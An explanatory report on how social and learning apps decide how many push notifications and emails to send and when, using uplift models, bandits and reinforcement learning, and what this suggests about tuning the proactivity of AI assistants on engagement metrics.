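# What engagement-optimized notifications show about AI assistants that learn when to speak up

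## Notification policies, engagement metrics and what users endorse

A push notification is a message that an app places on a phone's screen, whether or not the owner is using the app. Some notifications deliver news the owner is waiting for, such as a friend's reply. Many, like a digest of stories or a suggested video, exist largely to bring people back to the app. *PushGen* (2025), an industry paper on writing notifications with a language model, calls them crucial for keeping up the number of daily users. Large apps send notifications according to a *notification policy*, a rule, usually learned from data, for whether, when and how often to notify each user. *Notification volume* is the number of notifications a user gets in a given period.

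Makers of AI assistants now face much the same decision. *Proactivity* is the usual word for an assistant's messages, suggestions or actions that the user did not ask for at that moment. Meta, for instance, advertises that its personal agent Muse makes suggestions unprompted. Social and learning apps have been working on this problem for about a decade longer, and their engineers have published a good deal about how they handled it.

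### From event to logged response

Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*, a public description last updated in March 2025, explains how Facebook decides which notifications to deliver. An event, such as Facebook having a group to recommend to someone, generates a candidate notification. The system drops the candidate if the user's settings rule it out, then runs integrity checks. It scores the remaining candidates based on the type of notification, similarity to other items and how well they match what the user tends to interact with. It also predicts whether the user will click, open the app or turn off push notifications. It uses the score and predictions to decide whether to show the notification inside Facebook. It then repeats the scoring and predictions to decide separately whether to push the notification to the user's phone, where it can interrupt them.

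Twitter's engineers published their version as a short program in *Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The system periodically runs through all users. If a user is still under a daily limit, it collects candidate tweets, ranks them and picks one. A policy then decides whether to send that tweet. If the tweet is sent, the system logs a 1 if the user opens it and a 0 if not. These records train the next ranking models, according to *Learning to Rank For Push Notifications Using Pairwise Expected Regret* (2022), so the notifications users open affect which ones they get later.

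After an app decides to send a notification, systems outside its control affect whether a response is logged. Firebase's *Life of a message* (2019) explains that when Google's delivery service accepts a message, this means only that it will attempt delivery. Firebase's *Understanding message delivery* distinguishes messages sent, received, displayed and opened, but its standard reports show receipt and display only for Android phones. On Apple devices, an app learns that someone dismissed a notification only if the developer set this up beforehand, and Apple's *UNNotificationDismissActionIdentifier* adds that ignoring a notification or flicking away its banner does not count as a dismissal. When the log shows no response, therefore, the phone may have been off, or the person may have read the banner and needed nothing more, or been annoyed by it.

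Sending notifications involves separate choices about what to send, how many to send and when. Ranking determines what to send. A daily limit can determine how many, as can a *send threshold*, the score a notification must exceed to go out. Timing depends partly on whether a notification can wait. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) describes a queue at LinkedIn for items that can, such as a colleague's work anniversary. Every few hours, the system looks at the top item in each user's queue and either sends it or puts it back, while notifications about direct messages go out almost at once. The newest deployed system, described in *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), runs at the Chinese video app Douyin and has no fixed timetable. One component decides whether to send a notification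 now, and another decides how long to wait before the system considers the user again.

*LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) proposes a pipeline with separate parts for wording, frequency and send time. In practice, frequency and timing are linked, because a timing policy that withholds notifications often enough also reduces the number sent. A company can therefore send fewer notifications without intending to, which makes a fall in volume weaker evidence of restraint.

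### What engagement metrics leave out

An *engagement metric* is a measure of use. Clicks are the most direct such measure because each is tied to a single notification. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) lists click-through rate and time spent among the things its models optimize. But a click doesn't show that the interruption was welcome, since people can click out of curiosity or to clear a badge and later wish they had been left alone. A fast response doesn't show this either. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a research survey, reports a finding that people pay more attention to notifications, and respond faster, when they are under stress.

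Broader metrics don't track individual notifications. LinkedIn defines a *session* as a run of page views by one person on one type of device, ending after 30 minutes of inactivity. Session counts show that people visited, but not what they got from it. *Daily active users* is the number of people who use the app on a given day, and it counts a ten-second visit the same as a two-hour one. O'Brien and colleagues point out that notifications also raise this number almost automatically, since anyone who opens one becomes an active user for that day. *Time spent* counts an hour that someone regrets the same as one they found absorbing. *Retention*, the share of users who are still there after some weeks or months, comes closer to measuring users' considered judgment of the app, though people may stay because their friends are on it and put up with the notifications.

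Companies also track signs of irritation. Twitter measures *reachability*, the number of users who have push notifications enabled, LinkedIn counts how often people unfollow a kind of notification, and Douyin counts users who revoke the app's permission to send notifications.

These measures can move in opposite directions. In one arm of Twitter's 2022 experiment, engineers removed the filter that held back low-scoring tweets. Users got 16.78% more notifications than under the existing system. The share they opened fell by 11.97%, but daily active users rose by 0.41%. A team judged on daily users would have been tempted to keep a change that a team judged on open rate would have reversed.

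Predicting clicks also led Meta to send many Instagram notifications to people so active that they would have seen the stories anyway. The remedy is to estimate *uplift*, the change in an outcome caused by sending a notification. Uplift better measures what a notification achieved for the company, but it doesn't measure whether the user welcomed it, because a notification that brings someone back against their better judgment also has high uplift.

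### Rewards, tests and learning methods

A *reward* is the number that a learning system is designed to maximize. Yuan and colleagues give their system a reward of 1 if the user visits LinkedIn before the next decision and 0 otherwise. The system maximizes the sum over time, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ sets how much later visits count. With γ at 0.9, a visit ten steps from now counts about a third as much as a visit now.

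Douyin's reward is the user's activity minus a penalty, weighted by λ, for turning notifications off. Engineers can adjust λ on the running system without retraining it. Training covered values of λ from 0 to 1, and the paper seems to score both activity and opting out as 0 or 1, so the penalty for an opt-out would never exceed the reward for one active day. The reward doesn't account for users who keep notifications on but want fewer of them.

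Companies compare policies with *randomized tests*. They randomly assign users to the old policy or the new one, so that any difference beyond chance comes from the policy. LinkedIn's test ran for a week, Douyin's for 14 days and Twitter's for 33. Irritation may take longer than that to show. To measure slow effects, companies use a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group that they keep on a different policy, often for months. A blog post in *Analytics at Meta* (exde601e, 2023) quotes Facebook's data scientists on a yearlong test of sending only a few notifications. Usage gradually came back up, and by the end the people in the test were using Facebook more. This is the company's own account, but if it is right, a two-week test would have favored the policy that sent more notifications.

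A *bandit* is an algorithm that learns which option brings the highest reward by trying options and observing the reward of the one it chose. If it can send a reminder at 8 a.m. or 6 p.m., it tries both, shifts toward the hour that gets more responses, and occasionally tests the other. On a day when it chooses 8 a.m., it can't observe what response 6 p.m. would have brought. A simple bandit also ignores how one choice affects later ones. *Reinforcement learning* is a broader family of methods that learn a policy for a whole sequence of decisions, where an early decision can reduce the reward from later ones.

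Notifications are a good example of why the sequence of decisions matters. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a policy that counts only the immediate response will always send a notification, because a sent one has some chance of being opened and an unsent one has none. The harms, such as people learning to ignore the app, all come later. They instead used a reward that sums future opens, with a discount, but they acknowledge that this is still not the true objective, because a user can open a notification and get nothing of value from it.

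Offline reinforcement learning trains a system on logged data. LinkedIn's engineers chose it because a system that learns by live trial and error would expose real users to its mistakes.

### The endorsed rate

The *endorsed rate* is the number of interruptions a user approves of on reflection, as opposed to the number the user responds to. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the difference with a bowl of potato chips. A host can safely refill a bowl of salad that a guest has emptied, but a guest who empties a bowl of chips may want more or may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl out of reach.

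The paper shows that even a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy can make them worse off if it takes behavior as proof of preference. A company can therefore send too many notifications without being greedy. But engagement and welfare can also rise together, so a high response rate is not in itself evidence of over-sending.

Research on interruptions offers a more exact version. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (2013) defines the value of an alert as its expected benefit minus the expected disruption, which depends on what the user is attending to. The system has only uncertain information about this, so it averages over the possibilities. Suppose an alert has a benefit of 2 units and causes 1 unit of disruption if the user is idle and 6 if the user is concentrating. With a 30% chance of concentration, the expected disruption is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.5, which exceeds the benefit,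 so the alert should wait. The endorsed rate would then be the number of alerts that pass this test, though the tenth alert of a day is probably more disruptive than the first.

No log records whether users endorse the notifications they receive. Even when Facebook predicts how likely a user is to "want to receive this notification", the signals Meta lists are past clicks, time since the last visit, time since the user last looked at notifications, and device type. Researchers have to estimate endorsement by other means, and each has a serious weakness.

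Surveys can ask users about their notifications directly, as Li, Haines and colleagues (2022) did with Android users over a week in *Alert Now or Never*. But answers often depend on memory, which can be unreliable. *The Effect of Timing and Frequency of Push Notifications on Usage*, a trial of a stress-management app, includes interviews with six participants, only a few of whom could say accurately when and how often its notifications came. That is a small sample, but people who don't know how many notifications they get are poor judges of whether they get too many. Asking in the moment avoids relying on memory. In *BusyBody*, Horvitz, Koch and Apacible had a program ask computer users from time to time how interruptible they were, and *Continual Prediction of Notification Attendance with Classical and Deep Network Approaches* (2017) describes a phone study that asked eight times a day whether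 it was a good moment. However, each question is another interruption, and people who volunteer for eight a day may mind them less than most.

Changes to notification settings and mutes are real choices with consequences, and companies already have data on them. However, they are rare and coarse signals. In the highest-volume arm of Twitter's experiment, users got almost 25% more notifications than usual, and reachability fell by 0.08%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The users may not have minded, or people may put up with a lot before they change their settings, especially when the same app also sends messages they want.

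In *Understanding smartphone notifications’ user interactions and content importance*, 40 people labelled notifications that they had already received. These labels are more considered than clicks, but people going through old notifications are no longer busy. Their labels may reflect that a message was worth having but not that it arrived in the middle of a conversation.

Researchers can ask how much a user would pay to avoid an interruption, or would have to be paid to put up with it. This lets them compare different interruptions on one scale. But the answers are usually hypothetical and depend on how much money the person has, and people tend to demand more to accept a nuisance than they would pay to be rid of it.

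### Two questions

Did engagement targets produce more interruptions than users endorsed? Would the same happen with an AI assistant if its maker tuned its proactivity on *commercial metrics*? These are any measures a company tracks for revenue or growth, including engagement, subscriptions and paid usage.

Instagram, LinkedIn and Twitter have all described systems that sent fewer notifications than the ones they replaced and held engagement steady or raised it. That engagement-optimized systems send too many notifications therefore has to be shown, not assumed. A cut does not disprove it either, because a company can send fewer notifications than it used to and still send more than its users would choose.

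Proactive AI assistants seem to filter what they bring up much as notification systems do. *Context Graphs for Proactive Enterprise Agents* (2026) describes a workplace assistant that scores each item it might raise, keeps those scoring 0.45 or more, and passes along the top five. It does not raise the same item again for four hours unless the item has become more serious. The threshold could be set higher or lower, and whether users would endorse the result depends on what the developer measures when choosing it.

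## Company papers on how many notifications to send

*Volume optimization* is engineers' term for deciding how many notifications each user should get. LinkedIn took it up after members complained about email. In July 2015, according to The Independent, the company acknowledged that many members felt they got too many emails, and said it had cut 40% of them and that complaints had halved. Social Media Today later reported a cut of more than 50% and a 65% fall in complaints, also according to LinkedIn.

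If emails fell by half and complaints by 65%, complaints per email fell by about 30%. Either LinkedIn removed the emails that annoyed people most, or people minded each email less once they got fewer. Either explanation suggests that members had been getting more email than they wanted. But these were company-wide changes rather than a randomized test. Part of the cut also came from replacing several emails about connection requests with one weekly digest, which may have contained much the same information.

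### LinkedIn's email model

*Email Volume Optimization at LinkedIn* (2016) warns that a network can overwhelm its members if it sends a message for every news item and connection request. A network with no limit on messages can do this even if it isn't optimizing for engagement, so LinkedIn's early cuts in email volume are weak evidence that optimizing for engagement causes over-sending.

Two of the paper's authors also patented a version of the method. Gupta and Liang (2020), in *Active user message diet*, start with a model of how likely user u is to be active after getting n₁ emails of one type, n₂ of another, and so on:

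aᵤ = wᵤ₀ + wᵤ₁n₁ + wᵤ₂n₂ + …

Here wᵤ₀ is the user's activity with no emails at all, and each other w is the amount that one more email of that type adds. A second model predicts complaints in the same way:

cᵤ = cᵤ₁n₁ + cᵤ₂n₂ + …

The system looks for the smallest total number of emails that keeps expected activity above a target and expected complaints (unsubscribes and spam reports) below a ceiling. People whose activity barely responds to email should get very little of it.

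This formula gives more weight to irritation than most of the later ones, but it assumes that complaints rise linearly with the number of emails. The tenth email of the week therefore counts as no more annoying than the first. The company also chooses the activity target, and a higher target means more emails until complaints reach the ceiling. The patent doesn't show that the company used the method in this form.

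LinkedIn centralized its notification decisions in a system called Air Traffic Controller. A later talk, *Near Real Time AI Personalization for Notifications at LinkedIn* (2022), says the purpose of the models built on top of it is to maximize "member value", but LinkedIn's published formulas have to use something the company can count.

### From a limit on sends to one threshold

In the formula of Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis*, LinkedIn counts visits. The paper mainly concerns *badge* notifications, which change the number on an app's icon without showing a message. It turns the patent's problem around. Instead of sending as few notifications as possible for a given level of activity, the company gets as many visits as possible from a limited number of sends:

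- maximize Σ ΔFᵢyᵢ
- subject to Σ Pᵢyᵢ ≥ C_click
- and Σ yᵢ ≤ C_send, with each yᵢ between 0 and 1.

The decision yᵢ is 1 if the company notifies user i and 0 if it doesn't. ΔFᵢ is the uplift in the chance that the user visits within a set time, such as 24 hours. Pᵢ is the chance that the user clicks. C_click is the minimum number of expected clicks, which the authors include to keep notifications relevant, and C_send is the maximum number of sends.

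With millions of users this looks like a hard problem, but the two limits are all that connects one user's decision to another's. The standard approach is to put a price on each limit, measured in visits: κ₁ for a click and κ₂ for a send. Apart from a constant, the quantity to maximize becomes Σ yᵢ(ΔFᵢ + κ₁Pᵢ − κ₂). Each user's term now stands alone, so the company should send whenever that term is positive:

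ΔFᵢ + κ₁Pᵢ > κ₂

The send threshold, κ₂, is the same for every user. If the company lowers the limit on total sends, κ₂ rises until the total is within the limit.

This is an efficient way to use a fixed number of notifications, but it does little to protect individual users from getting too many. The limit applies to the total across all users, so someone who visits much more when notified can get a great many. Without the limit, κ₂ would fall to zero and the rule would send almost everything, as policies that count only the short-term response tend to do. The authors say the limit prevents overload, but they offer no method for choosing it. Whether users get more than the endorsed rate depends heavily on that choice.

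### Estimating uplift from logs

To estimate ΔF, LinkedIn's engineers modeled how long people take to visit after a notification. Often a second notification goes out before the person has visited, which makes it unclear which one led to a later visit. The engineers borrowed a solution from medical statistics, where a study may end before some patients have had the event it is tracking. For the first notification, the model records only that the person had not visited by the time the second went out.

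They then fitted a curve in which the chance of a visit within time T is 1 − exp(−λT^α), and found that α was below 1. So the longer someone has gone without visiting, the less likely they are to visit in the next few hours without a notification, and the more a notification raises that chance. A notification sent soon after the last one adds less, so the model spaces notifications out without a separate rule. They also found that each further increase in the badge count has less effect.

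Given one person who visited within 24 hours of a notification and one who didn't, the model would rank the visitor as more likely to visit 85% of the time, compared with 73% for a simpler model. But predicting visits is easier than predicting how a notification affects them. The data came from LinkedIn's ordinary operation, where the existing policy determined who got notified and when. If that policy tended to notify people just before they would have visited anyway, the model could overstate how many visits notifications caused. The authors considered a controlled experiment but rejected it as impractical, partly because participants would miss out on prompt notifications.

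LinkedIn's live test covered only the timing of notifications, not their volume. A click model had already selected the notifications, and every four hours the new model either released or held them. Over a week, sessions rose by 1.86% and the click rate by 2.51%, compared with sending everything immediately. The engineers also tried a rule that released a notification only if the badge count was 0 or 1. Their figures imply that this rule raised sessions by about 1.2% over immediate sending but lowered the click rate by about 1.9%, which they took as a sign of a worse experience. The test supports using the model for timing, but it doesn't show how the volume formula would change the number of notifications people get.

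### Why a click model picks the wrong people

An invented example shows why it matters whether a company ranks notifications by clicks or by uplift. Suppose it has four users and can send only two notifications.

| User | Chance of a click | Uplift in daily visits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Ranking by clicks selects A and C, for a gain of 0.01 + 0.08 = 0.09 visits. Ranking by uplift selects B and C, for a gain of 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.23 visits. User A is likely to click but would almost certainly have opened the app anyway, so notifying A adds only 0.01 visits.

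One notification to B gains 0.15 visits, which is more than two gain under the click model. A company that switches to uplift modeling could therefore halve its volume and still gain more visits than before. It could also keep sending two for a larger gain, so the switch reduces volume only if the company decides to send fewer.

Adding LinkedIn's minimum number of clicks would change the result again. If the company requires at least 0.5 expected clicks, the pair B and C no longer qualifies, because its total is only 0.43. The best pair that qualifies is A and B, with a gain of 0.16 visits. In the threshold formula, setting κ₁ to 0.5 gives A a score of 0.21, B 0.24, C 0.205 and D 0.035, so with a threshold of 0.207 the company would send to A and B.

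A might want these notifications, perhaps because they are a handy way to go straight to a friend's post. Ranking purely by uplift places them low even if A enjoys them, because they bring the company almost no extra visits.

### Pinterest's weekly budgets

Pinterest, an app for saving and sharing images, found the same pattern among its users. Zhao's talk *Notification Volume Optimization @ Pinterest* showed that the more days people had been active in the past 28, the more likely they were to click on emails.

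The company's first learned system, from early 2016, set how many days to wait before sending someone the same type of email again. The more a person clicked, the shorter the wait. The system didn't limit the total number of emails. Whenever engineers added a new type, volume rose, and weekly active users usually rose with it, so the engineers couldn't tell whether the new emails were good or whether sending more email had caused the increase.

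*Notification Volume Control and Optimization System at Pinterest* (Zhao, Narita and colleagues, 2018) describes the replacement system, which gives each user a weekly budget of notifications and spreads them over the week. On a day with budget available, it sends the highest-ranked candidate.

To set the budgets, the engineers first considered a simple score that multiplied the chance that the user would *not* come to the site unprompted by the chance of a click. In an invented example, a daily visitor with a 95% chance of coming anyway and a 40% chance of clicking scores 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, while an occasional visitor with chances of 30% and 20% scores 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. On Pinterest's data, the highest scores went to people who had been active on roughly 4 to 15 of the past 28 days.

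Zhao thought this score penalized very active users too heavily, because it treats notifications and unprompted visits as unrelated. It also doesn't account for the smaller effect of a second notification in a week. The final model therefore predicts a user's activity for each possible number of weekly notifications. The difference between the predictions for three and four is the value of the fourth, and Pinterest allots its notifications to the users for whom the next one is worth most. New users start with fewer than before, since the company doesn't yet know what they like, and get more as it learns.

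Pinterest's new system sent about 15% fewer emails and 5% fewer push notifications than a control group received. Click rates rose by about 20% for email and 17% for push, and daily active users rose by about 2%. If the click rate is clicks per notification sent, these figures imply about 2% more clicks on emails and 11% more on push notifications. This is fairly good evidence that Pinterest had been sending notifications that did little even for Pinterest. People who never opened its emails got far fewer. But when overall volume stayed the same, the new system sent more to occasional visitors, because more notifications would bring them back more often. Average volume can therefore fall while the people who respond most get more notifications.

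### Instagram's randomized drops

In 2022, Meta ran an experiment to measure the uplift from a daily push notification that listed Instagram stories a user could watch. Meta's click model favored highly active people, but the engineers couldn't just stop sending it to everyone in that group, since the notifications might have been partly why some of them were active.

So they randomly dropped half of all eligible digests and trained a neural network on the results to estimate, for each user:

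uplift = Pr(active if sent) − Pr(active if dropped)

Uplift can't be observed for any one person, since the same notification can't be both sent and dropped. The network estimates it from people with similar characteristics. This estimate is stronger evidence than LinkedIn's logs could provide, but it mostly captures the short-term effect of one notification. If someone learns to ignore Instagram because of months of digests, dropping one digest won't reveal it.

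Meta wanted to send a fixed share of eligible digests, but the network's uplift estimates drifted over time, so a fixed threshold let through more on some days than on others. Meta therefore converted each estimate into a rank, Z, spread evenly between 0 and 1. To send a share r of the digests, the system sends those with Z of at least 1 − r. If r is 0.3, it sends the 30% with the highest estimated uplift.

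This keeps the sending rate steady when the estimates drift, but it also means the top 30% go out even on a day when none of them would make much difference. Because r is a share of eligible notifications, Instagram still sends more if it creates more of them.

Meta says that Instagram sent "substantially" fewer notifications than under the click model and that engagement didn't decline. This is stronger evidence of over-sending than LinkedIn's email cuts, because the old system was already a learned one. It selected notifications by predicted clicks, and it sent more than Instagram needed even for its own engagement goals. It's harder to say whether users would endorse the notifications that remained, since a notification can have high uplift without being welcome.

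### Limits for each person

Other companies set limits person by person. *Nextdoor Notifications* (Jayasurya) describes a system at Nextdoor, a neighborhood social network, that gives each user weekly limits on emails and push notifications. A model sets these limits using clicks and unsubscribes.

Posts arrive throughout the week, so the system has to decide whether to send a notification about each one without knowing what will come later. Nextdoor first based each user's threshold on the previous week's scores. If a user's budget was five notifications, the threshold was last week's fifth-highest score. But unusual scores and outages made this threshold unreliable. The new method adjusts the threshold once a day, raising it if the user was sent more notifications than the budget over the past seven days and lowering it if they were sent fewer.

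Nextdoor tested its learned system against the old rules at the same volume. Email clicks rose by up to 40%, taps on push notifications by up to 23%, and daily active users by 8%. Because volume didn't change, the gains more plausibly came from better selection than from extra sending. Jayasurya writes that sending more can sharply raise engagement in the short term but eventually drives people to unsubscribe or delete the app.

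Uber describes firm limits for its push notifications, such as at most two a day and at least eight hours between them. A single threshold for all users doesn't guarantee either limit. A cap protects someone who can't resist notifications, but it also blocks a third one even when they would have welcomed it.

*A hybrid approach to personalize notification volume*, from Twitter (now X), describes how the company set a cap on push notifications for each user. Its engineers first grouped users by how they logged in and opened notifications, and tried different caps on each group. They then predicted each user's chances of logging in and of keeping push notifications on, and used those predictions to choose the cap. Reddit sets a new budget for each user every day, according to the engineering newsletter ByteByteGo. It trains its models on data from groups of users that it deliberately sent different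 volumes, then picks the budget with the best predicted engagement score. Varying the volume is a better way to study its effects than dropping one notification at a time, because it can show what happens when many notifications build up.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, uplift modeling had become ordinary practice. In their paper on Douyin's system, Zhang and colleagues describe one common approach, which is to estimate uplift for each user, calculate the best number of notifications and schedule them in advance. They object that such a schedule can't respond to what happens during the day. LinkedIn has also continued to work on planning whole sequences of notifications, most recently in *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025).

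Instagram's September 2025 ranking framework deals with repetitive notifications. Meta acknowledges that models trained on engagement can keep sending notifications about the same friend or the same part of the app because the user clicked on those before. Over time, Meta says, notifications can start to feel "spammy" and people may turn them off.

The framework multiplies each notification's usual score by a penalty:

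Score = R × (1 − w₁p₁) × (1 − w₂p₂) × …

R is the original score. Each p is 1 if the notification is too similar to a recent one in some respect, such as its author, and 0 otherwise. Each w sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a notification scores 0.50, and the penalty is 0.3 for a repeated author and 0.2 for a repeated type of content. If it repeats both, its score falls to 0.50 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28. The penalties are meant to add variety, but they can also reduce how many notifications are sent, because the best remaining notification must still pass a minimum score, which Meta calls the quality bar. With a bar of 0.30, this one would no longer be sent, and if no other notification passed, the user would get nothing.

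Meta says that daily volume fell significantly and the click rate rose, but gives no figures for either. Total clicks may still have fallen. For example, if volume fell by 30% and the click rate rose by 20%, total clicks would fall by 16%. In that case Meta would have given up engagement for a better experience, but without the figures readers can't tell whether it did.

The penalties apply to similar notifications, such as two about the same friend, so a user could get ten varied ones without any penalty. Meta plans to strengthen the penalties as a user gets more notifications or gets them close together, which would make the formula account directly for accumulated interruption.

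### Which costs to users count

LinkedIn's engineers have long recognized that sending too many notifications does harm. In a post quoted by Social Media Today, one of them, Changji Shi, wrote that excessive notifications lead members to complain, turn notifications off and use the app less. Zhao adds that email providers such as Gmail may start treating a company's messages as spam. But a company can know about these harms and still leave them out of the formula that decides what to send.

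| System | Target | Limit on volume | Costs to users in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn email, Gupta and Liang | Fewest emails for a set level of activity | Ceiling on complaints | Unsubscribes and spam reports |
| LinkedIn badges, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues | Added visits | Total number of sends | None |
| Pinterest, Zhao | Added activity | Weekly budget for each user | None in the reward described in the talk |
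| Instagram digests, Meta | Added activity | Fixed share of eligible digests | None |
| Instagram ranking, Meta | Predicted engagement, less a penalty for repetition | Quality bar | Repetition |
| Nextdoor, Jayasurya | Most relevant notifications | Weekly budgets for each user | Unsubscribes |

Pinterest's team checks after the fact whether people delete the app. In Instagram's 2022 formula, the reason to limit notifications is the computing needed to send each one. *Reinforcement Learning-based Product Delivery Frequency Control*, a paper about notification systems with billions of users, likewise balances daily metrics against processor and memory use. A limit meant to save computing can spare users some interruptions, but it would loosen if computing became cheaper, whatever users thought.

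Adding irritation to the threshold rule would be easy. With a ceiling on expected complaints, priced at κ₃, the rule becomes:

ΔFᵢ + κ₁Pᵢ − κ₃ × (chance of a complaint) > κ₂

Irritation is hard to measure well. Unsubscribes and spam reports count only the people annoyed enough to act. No system in the table subtracts anything for interrupting someone's concentration, or for an evening on the app that the user later regrets. These harms affect the formula only if they lead to a complaint or a lost visit.

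### What company papers leave out

Companies choose which systems to write about. A system that sent fewer notifications and raised engagement makes a good engineering post. Companies would find it awkward to advertise a system that increased both notifications and engagement, and they might never publish a failed attempt to send fewer. The published examples therefore show that optimization can reduce the number of notifications, but not how often it does.

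The effect of a cut also depends on the starting point. LinkedIn's 2015 cuts followed years of complaints, while Instagram's 2022 system replaced a click model. Readers can't judge either cut against the endorsed rate without knowing how many notifications people get, and companies tend to publish only percentages. A 15% cut takes someone from 20 notifications a week to 17, or from 4 to 3.4. If the endorsed rate were 5 a week, the first person would still be getting more than three times as many as they wanted, and the second was never getting too many.

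It can also be unclear what caused an improvement. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* notes that companies often credit "AI notifications" in general for gains that may come mainly from better targeting or timing. Nextdoor kept volume equal in its test, which separates better selection from extra sending, but most published results come from changing several things at once. The measures also differ. A session ends after 15 minutes of inactivity in LinkedIn's badge paper but after 30 in its later work on reinforcement learning, so a 1% rise in sessions doesn't mean the same thing in both.

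Some papers also treat engagement as if it showed what users think of the notifications. *Online Volume Optimization for Notifications via Long Short-Term Value Modeling* (2023), which sets notification volumes for new users, lists daily active users among its core measures of "user experience". Meta's *Instagram Notifications AI system* describes the best time for a less urgent notification as one that ensures "optimal user engagement and response". Longer tests can reveal delayed losses, as Facebook's yearlong test did, but even a long test that measures only engagement won't show whether people wanted to come back.

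## Company papers on when to send: bandits and reinforcement learning

Most formulas for notification volume don't distinguish between a user who gets five notifications with the same wording on Monday and a user who gets one each weekday evening. To tell these cases apart, companies use learning methods that take account of what the user has already received.

### Duolingo's choice of wording

The language-learning app Duolingo sends learners a daily reminder to practice. Its staff write the texts in advance, and the app used to pick one at random. *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (Yancey and Settles, 2020) describes the bandit that replaced the random choice. The bandit chooses only which text to send, so it doesn't change how many reminders a learner gets.

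Many texts suit only some learners or some days. One mentions a wager on keeping up a streak of daily practice, so it makes sense only to learners who have placed that wager. Others can go out only on Mondays. The algorithm is called "sleeping" because a text can be unavailable on a given day.

This makes raw success rates misleading. Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo* explains that people with very long streaks tend to complete a lesson whatever the reminder says, so a text written for them would look persuasive even if it did nothing. The engineers compare each text only with other texts that went to the same type of learner. This resembles uplift, but the comparison is with a different reminder rather than no reminder, so it can show which wording works best but not whether the learner needed a reminder.

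Duolingo's reward is a lesson completed soon after a reminder. The company has published a data set of 200 million reminders that records whether the learner responded to each one within two hours.

The word "recovering" refers to how texts wear out. The engineers found that a text works best when it is new to the learner, but an ordinary bandit finds the best option and keeps using it. So they subtract a penalty for recent use, which fades along the same kind of curve that Duolingo uses to model how people forget words:

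adjusted score = score − P × 0.5^(d/h)

Here d is the number of days since the learner last got the text, P is the full penalty, and h is the number of days the penalty takes to halve. As an invented example, suppose P is 0.02 and h is 10 days. A text that scores 0.050 and was sent yesterday drops to about 0.031. A text that scores 0.040 and was last sent 30 days ago drops only to about 0.038, because most of its penalty has worn off, so it now scores higher than the first. If Duolingo sent neither for another week, their scores would be about equal.

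Yancey and Settles report that the bandit raised daily active users by 0.5% and retention of new users by 2% over a strong baseline. The bandit doesn't set the number of reminders, so this is a fairly clear case of a company raising engagement without interrupting people more. But learners may not have welcomed the texts that worked best. Duolingo jokes that most people have swiped a reminder away and "probably felt a bit guilty", and when the reward is based on lessons, a text that gets someone to do a lesson through guilt counts as much as one that does so through encouragement.

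### Meta's choice of hour

Meta uses one system to decide how many promotional notifications to schedule for a user on a given day and another to decide at which hours to send them. *Personalized Execution Time Optimization for Billion-Scale Scheduled Jobs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the second system, which Meta has now run for more than four years.

Meta's models predict, for each hour of the day, how much time the user will spend in the app and how likely they are to click on a notification. Ordinary traffic provides little click data for the hours that the existing policy avoids, so Meta also sends notifications at random times, in at most 0.1% of traffic, to train the click model.

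Simply picking the highest-scoring hours works badly, because they tend to be next to each other. Someone who is active at 9 p.m. is probably active at 10 p.m. too, but a notification at 9 makes them less responsive to one at 10. So after the system picks an hour, it removes the neighboring hours before picking again. In a test with three notifications a day, removing two hours on each side raised engagement per notification by 2.2% and the number of daily users of the product by 0.15%.

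Notifications from different teams at Meta also interfered with each other, even when each type was sensibly timed on its own. In another test, ten types of push notification each went out once a day, and without coordination the system scheduled all ten for the user's best hour. When engineers moved five of them to other hours, engagement per notification rose by 0.7% for those five and by 0.13% for the five that stayed.

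The learned system raised engagement per push notification by about 8% compared with a simpler rule based on people's busiest hours, while scheduling the same number of notifications. It made no measurable difference for email, probably because people read email when they choose to.

But the system still optimizes for activity and clicks. Someone scrolling at 11 p.m. is likely to respond then, whether or not they want to be kept up. The system also favors hours when the person might have opened the app anyway. In a test on text messages, the best version raised engagement per message by 3.36% but Meta's daily users by only 0.068%. We would expect this gap if some of the extra engagement would have happened anyway, but it doesn't prove that most of it would have, because one type of message can't change a whole app's total very much.

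### Putting a value on waiting

Removing neighboring hours is a rule that engineers wrote by hand. Reinforcement learning instead tries to learn how one notification affects the next. The *state* is what the system knows about the user when it makes a decision. At LinkedIn this includes the badge count, the time of the last visit and the number of notifications in the past 24 hours. The *action* is what the system can do, such as send or hold. The value of an action, which engineers write as Q, combines the immediate reward with everything expected to follow:

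Q(state, action) = reward now + γ × value of the next state

Suppose the discount factor, γ, is 0.9, and sending a notification now gives an expected immediate reward of 0.10 and a future reward of 0.30. The total is 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37. Holding it gives no immediate reward but a future reward of 0.45, because a user who hasn't just been interrupted is more likely to respond later. The total is then 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405, so the system waits.

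With γ at 0.5, sending would be worth 0.25 and holding 0.225, so the system would send. The user is the same in both cases, and only the weight the company gives to future rewards has changed.

### Twitter's streaks

The hard part is estimating the two futures. At Twitter, O'Brien and colleagues based their estimate on *streaks*, the number of notifications in a row that a user had opened or ignored. If someone opens three in a row, their streak is 3, and if they ignore the next one, it drops to −1. Logged data showed that users were more likely than usual to open the next notification after a streak of opens, and less likely after a streak of ignored ones. The engineers used this pattern to calculate a separate send threshold for each combination of streak and type of user.

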